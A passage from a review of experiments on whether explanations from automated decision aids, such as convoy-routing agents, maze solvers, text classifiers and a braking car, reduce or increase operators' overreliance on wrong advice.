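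The link between this illusion and worse decisions is still an inference. Rozenblit and Keil measured how people rated their own knowledge and gave them no advice to follow or reject. The same feeling could even cause underreliance, if operators became so sure of their understanding of the task that they overruled an aid that was more accurate than they were.

### A false picture of the aid

An explanation that misstates the reason for a system's advice can mislead an operator about later cases. Suppose RoboLeader's messages gave fog as the reason for its detours, but it actually proposed them wherever earlier convoys had been slow. A commander who believed the messages would reject good detours on clear days because there was no fog. In heavy fog, the commander would trust RoboLeader to find a safe road, although its route choices did not depend on fog. Each message might look sensible by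 itself, but the errors would come from what the commander had learned from the messages together.

Designers often run this risk because many popular explanation methods analyse a model after it has produced its advice and only approximate how it did so. LIME and SHAP, for example, give each input a score for its influence on the result.

Fok and Weld doubt that faithfulness matters much in a single decision. In their view, an unfaithful explanation serves the operator well if it makes the answer easy to check, just as a person can guess an answer and then find a sound argument for it. A faithful explanation may be useless for checking if it consists of thousands of numerical weights. They also cite experiments in which people decided no better with models simple enough to inspect directly than with after-the-fact explanations. But they accept that faithful explanations may help people understand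 an aid's abilities better over time. A half-hour experiment would probably miss both that benefit and the harm from an unfaithful explanation.

An explanation can also mislead an operator when the aid reaches the right answer for a bad reason. The operator spots the flaw, rejects the advice and gets the case wrong. An operator who avoids this mistake still has to solve the problem from scratch, so the explanation saves no time.

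### One reason crowds out others

An accurate explanation can also mislead operators if it draws their attention away from opposing evidence. Fok and Weld give the example of an aid that judges whether a film review is positive and highlights the words that influenced it most. The review first praises the special effects and the theme, then complains about the characters and concludes that the film was terrible. The aid wrongly calls it positive. The highlighting may correctly show which words influenced the aid, but an operator who checks only those words will see support for the wrong answer.

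The problem arises because an explanation of this kind presents the evidence that led to the advice and omits the evidence against it. Confirmation bias and anchoring make this worse. *Confirmation bias* is the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, so an operator who leans towards the aid's answer will welcome a reason that supports it. *Anchoring* is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, so an operator who reads the advice and its explanation before looking at the case has little chance to form an independent view. Fok and Weld add that people who notice a mismatch between the explanation and their own intuition often find it easier to explain the mismatch away.

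*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) offers some indirect support. Participants could use both the AI's explanations and the underlying evidence. They tended to report relying on the AI more if they used the explanations more, and less if they used the evidence more. The link with explanations was weak (a correlation of 0.26), and causation may run the other way, since people who already trust an AI have less reason to look at the evidence.

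### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

These mechanisms could operate in any task, yet some explanations clearly help operators reject wrong advice. Vasconcelos and colleagues explain this by comparing the effort and benefit of each option an operator has. The operator can accept the advice without checking, do the task unaided, or use the explanation to check the advice. Accepting without checking takes no effort but risks an error. An explanation should reduce overreliance if checking with it takes much less effort than doing the task. If reading it takes as much effort as solving the problem, operators have no new reason to check.

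In five studies, researchers asked 731 people to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% accuracy of people working alone in pilot tests. Some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, that path crossed a wall, so anyone who traced it could discover the error. Rejecting a wrong suggestion did not guarantee the right answer, as it would in a yes-or-no task, because three other exits remained.

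The mazes measured 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares. Without explanations, people accepted more wrong suggestions in the medium mazes than in the small ones. Another group, of 170 people, saw the path as a list of directions ("left, left, up") beside the maze, which made the path much harder to follow. In the table below, a positive number means people relied less on wrong suggestions when they saw the highlighted path. The numbers are on the scale of the researchers' statistical model, not in percentage points.

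| Highlighted path compared with | Maze | Reduction in overreliance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion only | Small | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| Suggestion only | Medium | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| Suggestion only | Large | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| Written directions | Medium | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
| Written directions | Large | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |

The highlighted path clearly reduced overreliance only in the large mazes, where tracing a line saved much searching. It also raised accuracy there. The written directions gave the same route, but people who saw them relied on wrong suggestions about as much as people who saw no explanation.

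In a small follow-up with 15 people, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, which made the errors even easier to see. None of the participants accepted a wrong suggestion. This shows that people will reject advice they know to be wrong, but the design is not realistic, because an aid that could reliably detect its own illegal moves could avoid making them.

In a further study of 114 people working on large mazes, overreliance was lower when each correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent. In another, 76 people chose repeatedly between earning 100 credits with only a suggestion and earning less with a suggestion and an explanation. They gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path in a medium maze than in a small one, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions. People therefore seem to value an explanation more when it saves them more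 effort.

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation should above all let people check the aid's answer. They compare a good explanation to the solution of a hard puzzle, which may take hours to find but only moments to confirm. They tabulate 29 results from earlier experiments, including those with mazes, and ask whether people with the aid did better than both people alone and the aid alone. They did in all five cases where the explanation let people verify the answer. They also did in three of the other 24, but in those three, people did better than both even when they saw only the AI's advice and a confidence score, without an explanation. Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, and other researchers might have classified them differently. Doing better than both the person and the aid is also much harder than doing better than people given advice without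 an explanation, so the 21 failures don't show that the explanations made decisions worse.

Whether an operator can use an explanation to check advice depends on the question as much as on the explanation's format. A highlighted sentence that gives Einstein's birthplace is enough to confirm where he was born if the source is reliable, but a highlighted sentence in a film review isn't enough to confirm that the review is positive. Fok and Weld also imagine an aid that says which of three exits has the shortest route. Showing only the route to the recommended exit would hardly help, because the operator would still have to work out the other two, but showing the shortest route to each exit would let the operator compare them. Many decisions at work are similar, since an operator often has to know whether the recommended option is better than the alternatives, not just whether it is possible.

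The maze studies leave some doubt about how widely the account applies. Their explanations were always accurate and complete, the stakes were low, and some participants enjoyed the task. Vasconcelos and colleagues had earlier tried a similar design with questions about Wikipedia passages, but stopped that study early because the effects looked small. They suspect that even five paragraphs were so easy to skim that the highlighting saved little effort. This explanation fits their theory, but they arrived at it after seeing the results.

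Their account is also better at explaining why explanations fail to help than why they do harm. An operator who finds an explanation too laborious can ignore it, and should then do no worse than with advice alone, as happened with the written directions. For accuracy to fall, the explanation has to change what the operator does. It might take up time the operator needed to examine the evidence, or make the aid look more competent than it is. It might also offer something that feels like a check but cannot expose the error. An operator who reads the highlighted praise in the film review may feel that they have verified the answer with very little effort, whereas with the advice alone they might have read the review to the end.

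## Simulator experiments with operators

Explanations should be most likely to do harm when the operator is busy and the aid is sometimes wrong. In a simulator, researchers can create both conditions without endangering anyone. They can choose which advice is wrong, give participants other tasks at the same time, and score every decision. Many of these experiments compare a fuller explanation with a briefer one, not with advice alone.

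### Explaining why an aid makes mistakes

Some explanations describe an aid's general weaknesses instead of giving reasons for a particular piece of advice. Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) tested one in *The role of trust in automation reliance*. They showed students slides of terrain and asked whether each contained a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid gave its own answer. The students trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make mistakes they distrusted it, even when it was reliable. Students who knew why the aid might err trusted and relied on it more, including when it did not deserve their trust.

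Knowing why an aid sometimes fails helps an operator reject wrong advice only if the operator can recognise the cause of failure in a given case. Otherwise, the explanation only makes the operator more forgiving of the aid's failures. That would help an operator who was about to abandon a reliable aid, but harm one whose visual judgment was more accurate than the aid's. Because Dzindolet and colleagues compared people with and without the explanation, their result is fairly direct evidence that adding an explanation can cause overreliance.

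### Reasons for a detour

In the convoy task, Wright and colleagues put the explanation in each message instead. They ran two experiments, each with 60 people recruited at a university. Participants first trained for about an hour and a half and had to score at least 90% on a test of the map symbols and controls. In the first experiment, the map showed hazards only on the convoy's planned route. In the second, it also showed hazards on the detour, and RoboLeader's explanations covered all of them. One message listed a possible roadside bomb, a possible sniper and dense fog, and marked their importance as high, medium and low. The fullest version added how many hours old each report was.

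| Hazards shown on the map | RoboLeader's message | Wrong proposals accepted, out of 6 | Right proposals rejected, out of 12 | Correct decisions, out of 18 | Approximate *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned route | Proposal only | 3.25 | 0.85 | 14.10 | 1.4 |
| Planned route | Proposal and reason | 1.14 | 1.10 | 15.70 | 2.2 |
| Planned route | Proposal, reason and age of report | 2.65 | 0.75 | 14.70 | 1.7 |
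| Both routes | Proposal only | 1.00 | 3.75 | 13.20 | 1.5 |
| Both routes | Proposal and reasons | 0.90 | 3.80 | 13.30 | 1.5 |
| Both routes | Proposal, reasons and ages of reports | 1.50 | 3.10 | 13.40 | 1.3 |

The values of *d′* (sensitivity) are rough because they come from group averages and not from each person's answers.

In the first experiment, people who saw the short reason accepted far fewer wrong proposals. They rejected hardly any more right ones, so they had not simply become more sceptical. The improvement was widespread. Of the 20 people who saw only the proposal, six accepted every wrong one and two accepted none. Of the 40 people who saw a reason, with or without the age of the report, 15 accepted none.

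Adding the age of the report to the short reason did statistically significant harm. People who saw the age made 0.6 fewer of these errors on average than people who saw no explanation, but the standard error of that difference was about 0.7, so the fullest explanation may have been somewhat better than none, no different, or slightly worse.

Overall accuracy is even weaker evidence. The three groups' scores out of 18 did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.145). Twice as many proposals were right as wrong, and nearly everyone accepted the right ones, so the total scores diluted the groups' differences on the wrong ones. A designer who looked only at total scores might have concluded that the choice of message made no difference.

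Wright and colleagues count every acceptance of a wrong proposal as complacent behaviour, but some may have been reasonable caution. The researchers had told participants in the first experiment that the detour was at least as safe as the planned route, so someone who could not work out whether a hazard was real could sensibly take the detour.

A designer who relied on participants' ratings would have chosen the wrong message. On a trust scale from 12 to 84, the average was 58.6 for the proposal alone, 54.4 with the short reason and 61.6 with the age added. Participants who saw the age trusted RoboLeader significantly more than those who saw the short reason, even though they caught fewer of its errors. Usability ratings were also lowest with the short reason. This may be because people who keep noticing an aid's mistakes think less of it.

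### More facts on the map

In the second experiment, explanations made no significant difference to the number of wrong proposals people accepted. The group with the fullest explanation accepted an average of 0.5 more wrong proposals than the group with none. This is the only comparison in the two experiments where people with an explanation accepted more wrong proposals than people without one, and it could easily be due to chance. The same group also rejected the fewest right proposals and had the highest total score by a small margin. If the difference is real, the fullest explanation mostly made people more willing to accept proposals, both right and wrong.

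The fuller map appears to have had a much larger effect than any explanation. Among people who saw only the proposal, wrong acceptances fell from 3.25 in the first experiment to 1.00 in the second. Wright and colleagues conclude that knowing more about the surroundings can reduce complacency even without explanations from the aid. However, rejections of correct proposals rose from 0.85 to 3.75, total scores did not improve, and *d′* hardly changed. People with the fuller map seem to have been more willing to reject proposals but no better at judging them. They could see hazards on the detour, which gave them a reason to stay on the planned route whether or not that was correct. The comparison needs some caution because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two experiments. They also did not test whether people would do better with the map and no recommendation, which other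 researchers have tried as a remedy.

Longer explanations may have made participants worse at spotting armed people in the camera feeds. In the first experiment, all three groups found about 45. In the second, where explanations were much longer, participants found 47.7 with the reasons, 40.3 with the reasons plus the ages, and 45.3 with no explanation. The difference between the two explanation groups was just short of significance (*p* = 0.052), and Wright and colleagues report no test of the fullest explanation against none. Because the simulation paused for each decision, participants could finish reading without missing anything on the cameras. A real convoy would keep moving, so a long message might do more harm.

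### Complacent or overwhelmed?

Eye tracking can help explain why people accepted wrong proposals. In *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Complacent Behavior* (2017), Wright, Chen and colleagues used a convoy task in which participants had limited information about their surroundings, and compared participants' decisions with where they had looked on the screen. They concluded that people who saw no explanation were probably complacent, while people who saw the fullest explanation were more likely overwhelmed by the amount or type of information and had trouble using it.

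Other measurements from the first experiment fit overload less well. A standard workload questionnaire found no significant difference between the groups. Pupils tend to widen with mental effort, but among the 36 people with usable recordings, those given the fullest explanation had the narrowest pupils on average, although this difference was not significant either. Contrary to what would be expected from overload, people who saw the age as well as the short reason tended to report less time pressure and frustration than those who saw only the short reason, and they scored significantly better on questions about the people and objects around the convoy.

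Wright and colleagues suspect that participants found the age of the report ambiguous, which fits the questionnaire results better than overload does. They think this ambiguity led participants to defer to RoboLeader, and that participants may have watched their surroundings at the expense of the route decisions. The distinction matters for design because shortening the message would help an overloaded operator, but not one who is unsure what it means. The researchers had told participants that the figure was the age of RoboLeader's information, but not how to use it. A rule such as "ignore fog reports more than three hours old" might have prevented much of the harm while keeping the figure on the display.

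Decision times do not clearly show whether people were complacent. When people in the first experiment accepted a wrong proposal, they took 8.0 seconds on average with no explanation, 6.1 with the short reason and 7.9 with the age added. The people with the short reason were the fastest to accept wrong proposals but did so least often, so fast acceptance is not a reliable sign of complacency. In the second experiment, people who saw the reasons took longer to accept a wrong proposal (14.4 seconds) than to reject one (11.3 seconds). Wright and colleagues take this as a sign that those people had thought about the proposal and misjudged it.

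### A car that explains its braking

An operator may also need an explanation for something that automation does without asking. Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014), in *Why did my car just do that?*, tested spoken messages in a driving simulator built from half a Ford Mustang. The car braked automatically when an obstacle or a pedestrian suddenly appeared, and the driver did everything else. Sixty-four students drove a 12-kilometre course through city streets, suburbs and a highway. About a second before the car braked, they heard one of three messages or none:

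- *how*: "Car is braking"
- *why*: "Obstacle ahead"
- *how and why*: "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead"

Koo and colleagues recorded collisions, speeding, traffic-light violations, missed stop signs, driving time and how often the car went over the edge of the road. Only the last measure showed a significant effect. Drivers who heard the "how" message alone went over the edge 2.81 times on average, while those who heard both "how" and "why" did so 1.06 times. The "why" message made no difference when drivers did not also hear "how".

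The word "explanation" could cover all three messages, which sometimes makes this result hard to classify. "Car is braking" announces an action without giving a reason, so the poor driving that followed is not evidence that giving a reason does harm. Drivers drove better when the announcement also included the reason. A plain announcement may still be worse than silence. Koo and colleagues think it led drivers to feel that the car was in charge, so they paid less attention to steering, which was still their job. They also suggest that drivers may have been distracted by wondering why the car was braking. The experiment did not test either idea.

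The evidence for the driving benefit is weak. With six measures, one significant result can easily arise by chance, and the *p* value for this one was about 0.01. Each of the four groups had only 16 drivers. The car braked only when something was in the way, so the experiment can't show whether a message would make drivers accept unnecessary braking.

The combined message went with the best driving, but according to Koo and colleagues it also made drivers the most anxious, annoyed and frustrated, while "Obstacle ahead" alone made them feel best. The exact size of this effect is unclear because the paper defines higher scores as more positive but gives the highest score to the group it describes as the least positive. Drivers who heard a reason, with or without the announcement, found the car more intelligent, helpful, dominant and reliable overall than drivers who did not. Koo and colleagues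 recommend the combined message for critical situations and the reason alone for less critical ones.

### Choosing between unmanned vehicles

Much of the evidence that explanations help comes from a task in which an operator picks one of two unmanned vehicles for a mission. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports a version in which 131 students each completed 200 missions. Each vehicle was scored on how long it would take to arrive, how easily others could discover it and how much fuel it would use. The importance of each score varied by mission, and map conditions such as rain could raise or lower a score. An aid recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time. Participants had up to 25 seconds to choose.

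In half of the missions, the display showed only how much weight the aid gave each score. In the other half, it also showed which vehicle the aid rated better on each score, with bar charts of its calculations and the conditions it had included. When the aid gave wrong advice, these charts contained the mistake. A condition might be missing, or the aid might have added the wrong amount for it. Anyone who compared the charts with the map could find the mistake.

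With the charts, participants followed correct advice more often, reached correct decisions faster and reported a lower workload. They also trusted the aid more and found it easier to use. But they did not reject wrong advice any more often. Sensitivity (*d′*) improved by roughly a third of a standard deviation, entirely because participants followed correct advice more often. For the same reason, they became more inclined to agree with the aid.

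This is an improvement in accuracy, but it would not prevent accidents caused by following wrong advice. At least the charts did not increase overreliance.

The charts did not lead people to reject wrong advice more often, even though they let people check the aid's work. This seems to conflict with the theory that explanations help when they make checking easier, but a detail of the design may explain the result. In 10% of the missions where the aid was right, its calculations contained a mistake too small to change the recommendation. The researchers added these missions so that participants could not reject advice merely because they had found an error. Participants also had to work out whether the error mattered, which took more effort than noticing that a line crossed a wall in a maze.

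Other results with similar tasks are mixed. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* describes two studies by Tatasciore and colleagues in which greater transparency improved sensitivity, again more by helping people follow right advice than by helping them reject wrong advice. It also cites an experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) in which greater transparency made people more biased towards the aid, less likely to reject wrong advice and worse at telling right advice from wrong. That experiment comes closer to demonstrating harm than either convoy experiment because sensitivity fell.

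The students in the 2024 experiment could concentrate on choosing vehicles, while the convoy participants also had other tasks. The students learned after each mission whether they and the aid had been right. Few operators get such quick and complete feedback, and it may have taught the students how to read the charts. The simpler display also contained some information about the aid's reasoning, so the experiment had no advice-only condition.

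### Confidence, reliability and stakes

The 2024 experiment also tested a different, short explanation by showing about half of the participants whether the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident in each recommendation. They had learned in training that these labels meant 90% and 60%. Seeing the labels did not improve accuracy, save time or change trust overall, with or without the charts. Participants did use the labels, but the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. When the aid was only somewhat confident, they rejected more wrong advice but also more right advice, took longer and reported a higher workload.

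Even advice labeled "somewhat confident" was more likely right than wrong, so a person with no other information would do best to follow the aid every time. The label could still help by showing people when to check the advice more carefully. Participants did slow down on missions with that label, but they did not get significantly better at telling right advice from wrong.

A confidence display may help more when low confidence means that the advice is probably wrong. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* contrasts its result with a 2006 study by McGuirl and Sarter, in which pilots used a decision aid to deal with ice forming on an aircraft in flight. The aid was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high and 25% when it was low. Pilots who saw its current confidence were less prone to automation bias than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. Many of them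 reported that they always rejected low-confidence advice, which was a good rule on average but meant rejecting the quarter of that advice that was right.

An aid's reliability also seems to affect how closely people read its explanations. Gegoff and colleagues, whose work the 2024 paper summarises, told participants before each block of missions how reliable the aid would be. Greater transparency helped people follow right advice and reject wrong advice when the aid was less reliable, but it did not help them reject wrong advice when the aid was highly reliable. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people may have expected the highly reliable aid to be right and so not examined its explanations closely. If so, explanations offer the least protection against the rare errors of a very good aid, which operators also have the least practice in spotting.

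High stakes can encourage people to check an aid's advice. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues varied how much money participants stood to gain or lose on each choice of vehicle. Participants could verify the aid's advice with a calculator, but using it carried a penalty. When the stakes were high, they used the calculator more often and rejected more wrong advice, though they also reported a higher workload. Greater transparency made them use the calculator less and removed the extra time they otherwise took over high-stakes decisions, but it did not make their decisions more accurate.

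Loft and colleagues regard the reduction in time and checking as a benefit, which is fair if the explanation gave people the information they would have used the calculator to find. Checking less would be dangerous if the explanation only made them feel that they no longer needed to check. Accuracy did not fall, so there is no sign that skipping checks did harm in this task. It might do harm with an aid whose explanations hid its errors, because the calculator would then be the only way to find them.

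### Differences between operators

An explanation can help some operators and not others, and average results can hide this difference. *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025) reports another experiment with unmanned vehicles, which compared no, medium and high transparency. Attention control is the ability to focus on what a task requires and stay focused on it. Greater transparency helped people with better attention control use the aid more accurately, but it did not benefit people with poorer attention control. The experiment did not find that explanations harmed the second group. Still, a designer who tested a display on people with unusually good attention control would overestimate how much it would help everyone else.

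The convoy experiments contain similar hints. In the first, people who were better at mentally rotating objects made more correct decisions than others when they saw the short reason, but did about as well as others without a reason or when the age was added. In the second, people with a larger working memory accepted fewer wrong proposals. Scores on a questionnaire about attitudes to automation were also related to how many wrong proposals people later rejected, but only in the groups with explanations. These patterns are suggestive at best, because the statistical tests did not show that the effect of the explanation differed between kinds of people, and Wright and colleagues made many such comparisons with only 20 people in each group.

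In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) tested whether letting each operator choose how much to see would improve accuracy, as it might if operators differ. The study again used unmanned vehicles. Greater transparency improved accuracy, but people who could choose the level were no more accurate than people with a fixed one. This may be because operators are poor judges of what they need, as the trust ratings in the first convoy experiment also suggest.

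### Professional crews

An interface that confuses students in a two-hour experiment may be one that a trained operator would read easily. In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) studied licensed crews in a simulator that reproduced the full operation of a nuclear power plant. In two experiments, the displays showed what automation was doing to individual parts of the plant, including the activity of controllers, protection systems and interlocks, which block an action unless certain conditions hold. Making this activity visible appeared to improve the crews' performance.

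Skraaning and Jamieson think such displays can compensate for the effects of hidden automation. For example, if a pump doesn't start because an interlock has blocked it, a display that shows the interlock saves the crew from searching for a fault in the pump. The crew only has to notice a fact about the plant that explains what it has just seen, rather than judge an argument or decide how far to trust a recommendation. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a review of transparency research, similarly reports faster responses to minor and major system upsets with this kind of display.

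In the third experiment, automation carried out whole operating procedures, and separate displays showed what this software agent was doing. The benefits did not appear again, though this is not evidence that the displays did harm. Following an agent through a procedure may be harder than seeing the state of one component, and a separate display may compete for the crew's attention. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because it changed both the kind of automation and the way the crew saw it. Skraaning and Jamieson advise designers not to assume that what worked for components will work for agents.

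Hiding automation from operators can be far worse than explaining it badly. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, discuss the Boeing 737 MAX accidents as an example. They cite emails between the developers and the regulator as evidence that the developers deliberately hid MCAS, an automatic flight-control function, from pilots. Hiding automation can free an operator's attention while it works, but it leaves the operator without an explanation when it fails.

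In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 ship navigators to interpret information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* lists this experiment with studies of nuclear operators, soldiers and supervisors of automated driving, and concludes that experts in realistic tasks have generally performed better with greater transparency. This is some evidence that the benefits are not confined to students. But interpreting what a system shows is a different task from deciding whether to reject its advice, and an operator can understand a plan and still fail to notice that it is wrong.

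These experiments are hard to combine into a rule about how much to explain. Many use the three levels of the situation-awareness-based transparency model, but Skraaning and colleagues found that designers had interpreted the levels inconsistently, sometimes within one interface, so the same kind of information could count as different levels in different displays. The researchers judged the evidence for the model's predictions "not compelling", with mixed results for performance and mostly weak ones for workload. A finding that "level 2" helped therefore gives little guidance to a designer who doesn't know what was on the screen.

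## Experiments that explain a classifier's advice

A simulator gives people several tasks at once, so it is often unclear whether an explanation misled them or took up their time. Online experiments remove the other tasks. Most use a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, such as positive and negative reviews. Participants judge a few dozen cases, see the classifier's label for each and give a final answer. Some see only the label, while others also see highlighted words, similar examples, a rule or a confidence figure. Recruiting hundreds of people online is cheap, so researchers can afford to include a label-only group, which many simulator studies lack.

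Several influential experiments of this kind date from 2018 to 2020, when researchers mainly asked whether explanations help at all. Researchers have since looked more at what explanations contain and what happens when they are wrong.

### A reason that added little

Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020) used a simple form of the design in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* They recruited 300 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Half judged from census data whether a person had a high or low income, and the other half judged whether a criminal defendant would reoffend within two years. For each task, one group worked alone, one saw the AI's answer, and one saw the answer with a rule. The rule listed a few facts about the person that were enough to determine the AI's answer, whatever the other facts were. Everyone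 judged 50 cases and learned after each one whether they had been right.

The AI predicted incomes correctly about 84% of the time and reoffending 69% of the time. On incomes, people who saw the AI's answer did better than people working alone, but also showing the rule made no significant difference (*p* = 0.28). On reoffending, the three groups did not differ significantly. The rule did not make people follow the AI more often, and it did not significantly change their confidence or speed. Many participants may hardly have used it. Among those who saw the AI's answers, 80 described a strategy based on the facts of the case without mentioning the AI, and only 16 said they had mainly followed the AI.

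These results make a large benefit or harm unlikely, but they can't exclude a small one. Each group had 50 people, and scores in the unaided reoffending group had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. With that much variation, the experiment could easily miss a difference of 3 points between two groups, and it was even less likely to detect a loss of 1.6 points, as in the earlier worked example.

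### More convincing whether right or wrong

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) found in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that earlier studies reporting benefits from explanations had used AIs much more accurate than the participants, so following the AI more often would have been enough to raise participants' accuracy. In one of those studies, people identified fake hotel reviews with 51.1% accuracy alone and 74.6% with help from an AI that provided explanations, but the AI alone was 87.0% accurate.

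Bansal and colleagues chose cases on which people and the AI were about equally good. The 1,626 participants judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive, or answered 20 LSAT questions. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. Unaided people in pilot studies scored 87% on the beer reviews, 85% on the book reviews and 67% on the LSAT questions. The final studies had about 100 people in each group. Every group that had the AI's help saw its answer and a confidence figure. Some groups also saw highlighted words that supported the answer or, for the LSAT, a short written argument for it.

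People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right about 89% of the time on beer reviews, compared with 82% for people working alone. When the supporting words were also highlighted, accuracy was 88%. No kind of explanation significantly improved overall accuracy in any of the three tasks.

On the beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The totals combine these two effects. The AI was wrong on only eight of the 50 beer reviews, so the loss had little effect on the total for that task.

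Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about one, people who saw highlights did about 5% better than people who saw only the confidence figure. Bansal and colleagues note that most people could judge these reviews correctly without help, and suggest that participants who saw the AI make obvious mistakes learned to rely on it less. In a sample of written comments, 30% of people who judged book reviews said they had mostly ignored the AI, compared with 11% of those who answered LSAT questions.

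Some participants' comments suggest how highlights could do harm. Of those who mentioned using the explanations, 27% in the beer task and 32% in the book task said the highlights had helped them read faster. Such readers could miss contrary evidence, as in Fok and Weld's film review. Bansal and colleagues tried to prevent this by also highlighting evidence for the other answer, either every time or only when the AI's confidence was low. The second version made people agree less with uncertain advice but did not significantly raise their accuracy. Highlights chosen by one of the researchers instead of the AI also did not significantly improve accuracy, although more people rated these explanations as useful (53% against 38% in the beer task).

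Every group with the AI saw a confidence figure, so the experiment doesn't show whether highlights are worse than the AI's answer alone. Everyone working on a task also saw the same cases, so the evidence about wrong advice comes from just eight beer reviews, eight book reviews and seven LSAT questions. Other mistakes might have been easier or harder to spot.

The 2026 experiments described earlier had mixed results. The result in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* matches this one, but Cohen and colleagues found a large gain in accuracy in their LSAT experiment.

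### Seeing how a model works

Another way to explain advice is to show the calculation that produced it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated apartment prices with a model's help. The design was similar to that of the experiments with classifiers, except that the model predicted a price instead of choosing a category. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and, for nearly all apartments, the same predicted price. Some people also saw the model's formula, which used either two of the facts or all eight. The others, for whom the model was a black box, form an advice-only condition.

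The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it priced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high. A person who read the formula could in principle have found this flaw.

In the first experiment, people who saw the formula stayed closer to that excessive price than people who did not. Their estimates were also less accurate for a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. People with no model came closest to that apartment's true price, although the model helped greatly on ordinary apartments. In the table below, "harm" means that people who saw the formula corrected the excessive price less.

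| Participants | What the researchers changed | Effect of showing the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1,250 | Original design, with New York prices | Harm |
| 750 | Prices cut to a tenth, close to typical US prices | Harm |
| 999 | People estimated every price before seeing the model | No significant difference |
| 397 | No warning about unusual apartments | Harm |
| 403 | A warning that the apartment was unusual | No significant difference |

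The last two rows are halves of a single experiment. Its results support the researchers' view that the formula distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. In the first two experiments, people had also guessed what the model would predict before they gave their own estimate. Those who could see the formula guessed accurately, so their high guess might have pulled their own estimate upwards. The fourth experiment left out this step and the harm remained, so this anchoring can't be the whole explanation. The warning is less conclusive evidence of distraction because it told people to take the unusual layout into account, which might reduce the error whatever its cause.

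The formula did improve understanding. People who saw the version with two facts were best at predicting the model's output, yet on ordinary apartments they followed the model no more closely than people who saw a black box that used all eight. The third experiment confirmed this with a measure called *weight of advice*, the share of the distance between a person's first estimate and the model's prediction that the person moves:

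weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first estimates $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million gives the prediction a weight of 0.5. Average weights did not differ significantly between the two groups.

This is some of the best evidence that an accurate explanation can make decisions worse than advice alone, because the comparison is with an advice-only condition and the harm appeared in three of the four experiments. The evidence applies to large errors on unusual cases, and each experiment had only two such cases. The third experiment also suggests that the harm depends on the order of events. People who had already looked at the apartment and committed to a price may have noticed what was odd about it. Later researchers have tested having people commit to their own answer first, a form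 of cognitive forcing, as a remedy.

The warning about unusual apartments described when the model might fail, not how it worked. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested a broader version of this idea with 225 people. Participants were told how well an AI performed on particular groups of cases, in tasks involving fake reviews, satellite images and birds. These descriptions could raise accuracy by helping people spot the AI's failures and by making them rely on it more where it was more accurate. The descriptions were tied to cases that people could recognise, unlike the general account of the aid's errors in the camouflaged-soldier experiment.

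### People who think they know the task

How an explanation affects people may also depend on what they believe about their own skill. In *I Can Do Better Than Your AI* (Schaffer, O'Donovan and colleagues, 2019), 529 people played a game in which they split a restaurant bill with two simulated diners. In each round, the player ordered a cheap hotdog or an expensive lobster. Lobster earned more points in any single round, but the simulated diners tended to copy the player's last order, so hotdogs could earn more over time. Players could move the mouse over an adviser called the Dining Guru to see which dish it recommended. About half of the players also saw a bar chart of the points the adviser predicted for each dish.

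Players who said they were more familiar with such games scored worse on a test of the rules and made fewer of the best moves. They also reported more trust in the adviser but followed it less. The chart clearly affected how often people took advice only in the quarter who claimed the least familiarity, where adherence rose from about 30% to 40%. Following more advice probably helped them, because players chose the best dish in 59% of rounds on average, while the adviser was right 60% of the time at its most error-prone and 78% at its best.

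Among the quarter of players who claimed the most familiarity, the chart did not significantly change how often they followed advice, but they became worse at estimating how the other diners were behaving. Schaffer and colleagues call this automation bias, although they did not show that the chart led these players to accept more wrong advice. The result is better evidence that reading the chart distracted them from the game, and the researchers also favour information overload as the cause.

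Self-rated familiarity predicted skill poorly here, so designers should be careful about asking operators how much explanation they need. The display may distract the very operators who claim to know the task well. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) tested whether a tutorial on the AI's fallibility would help people who overestimate themselves.

### When the explanation itself is wrong

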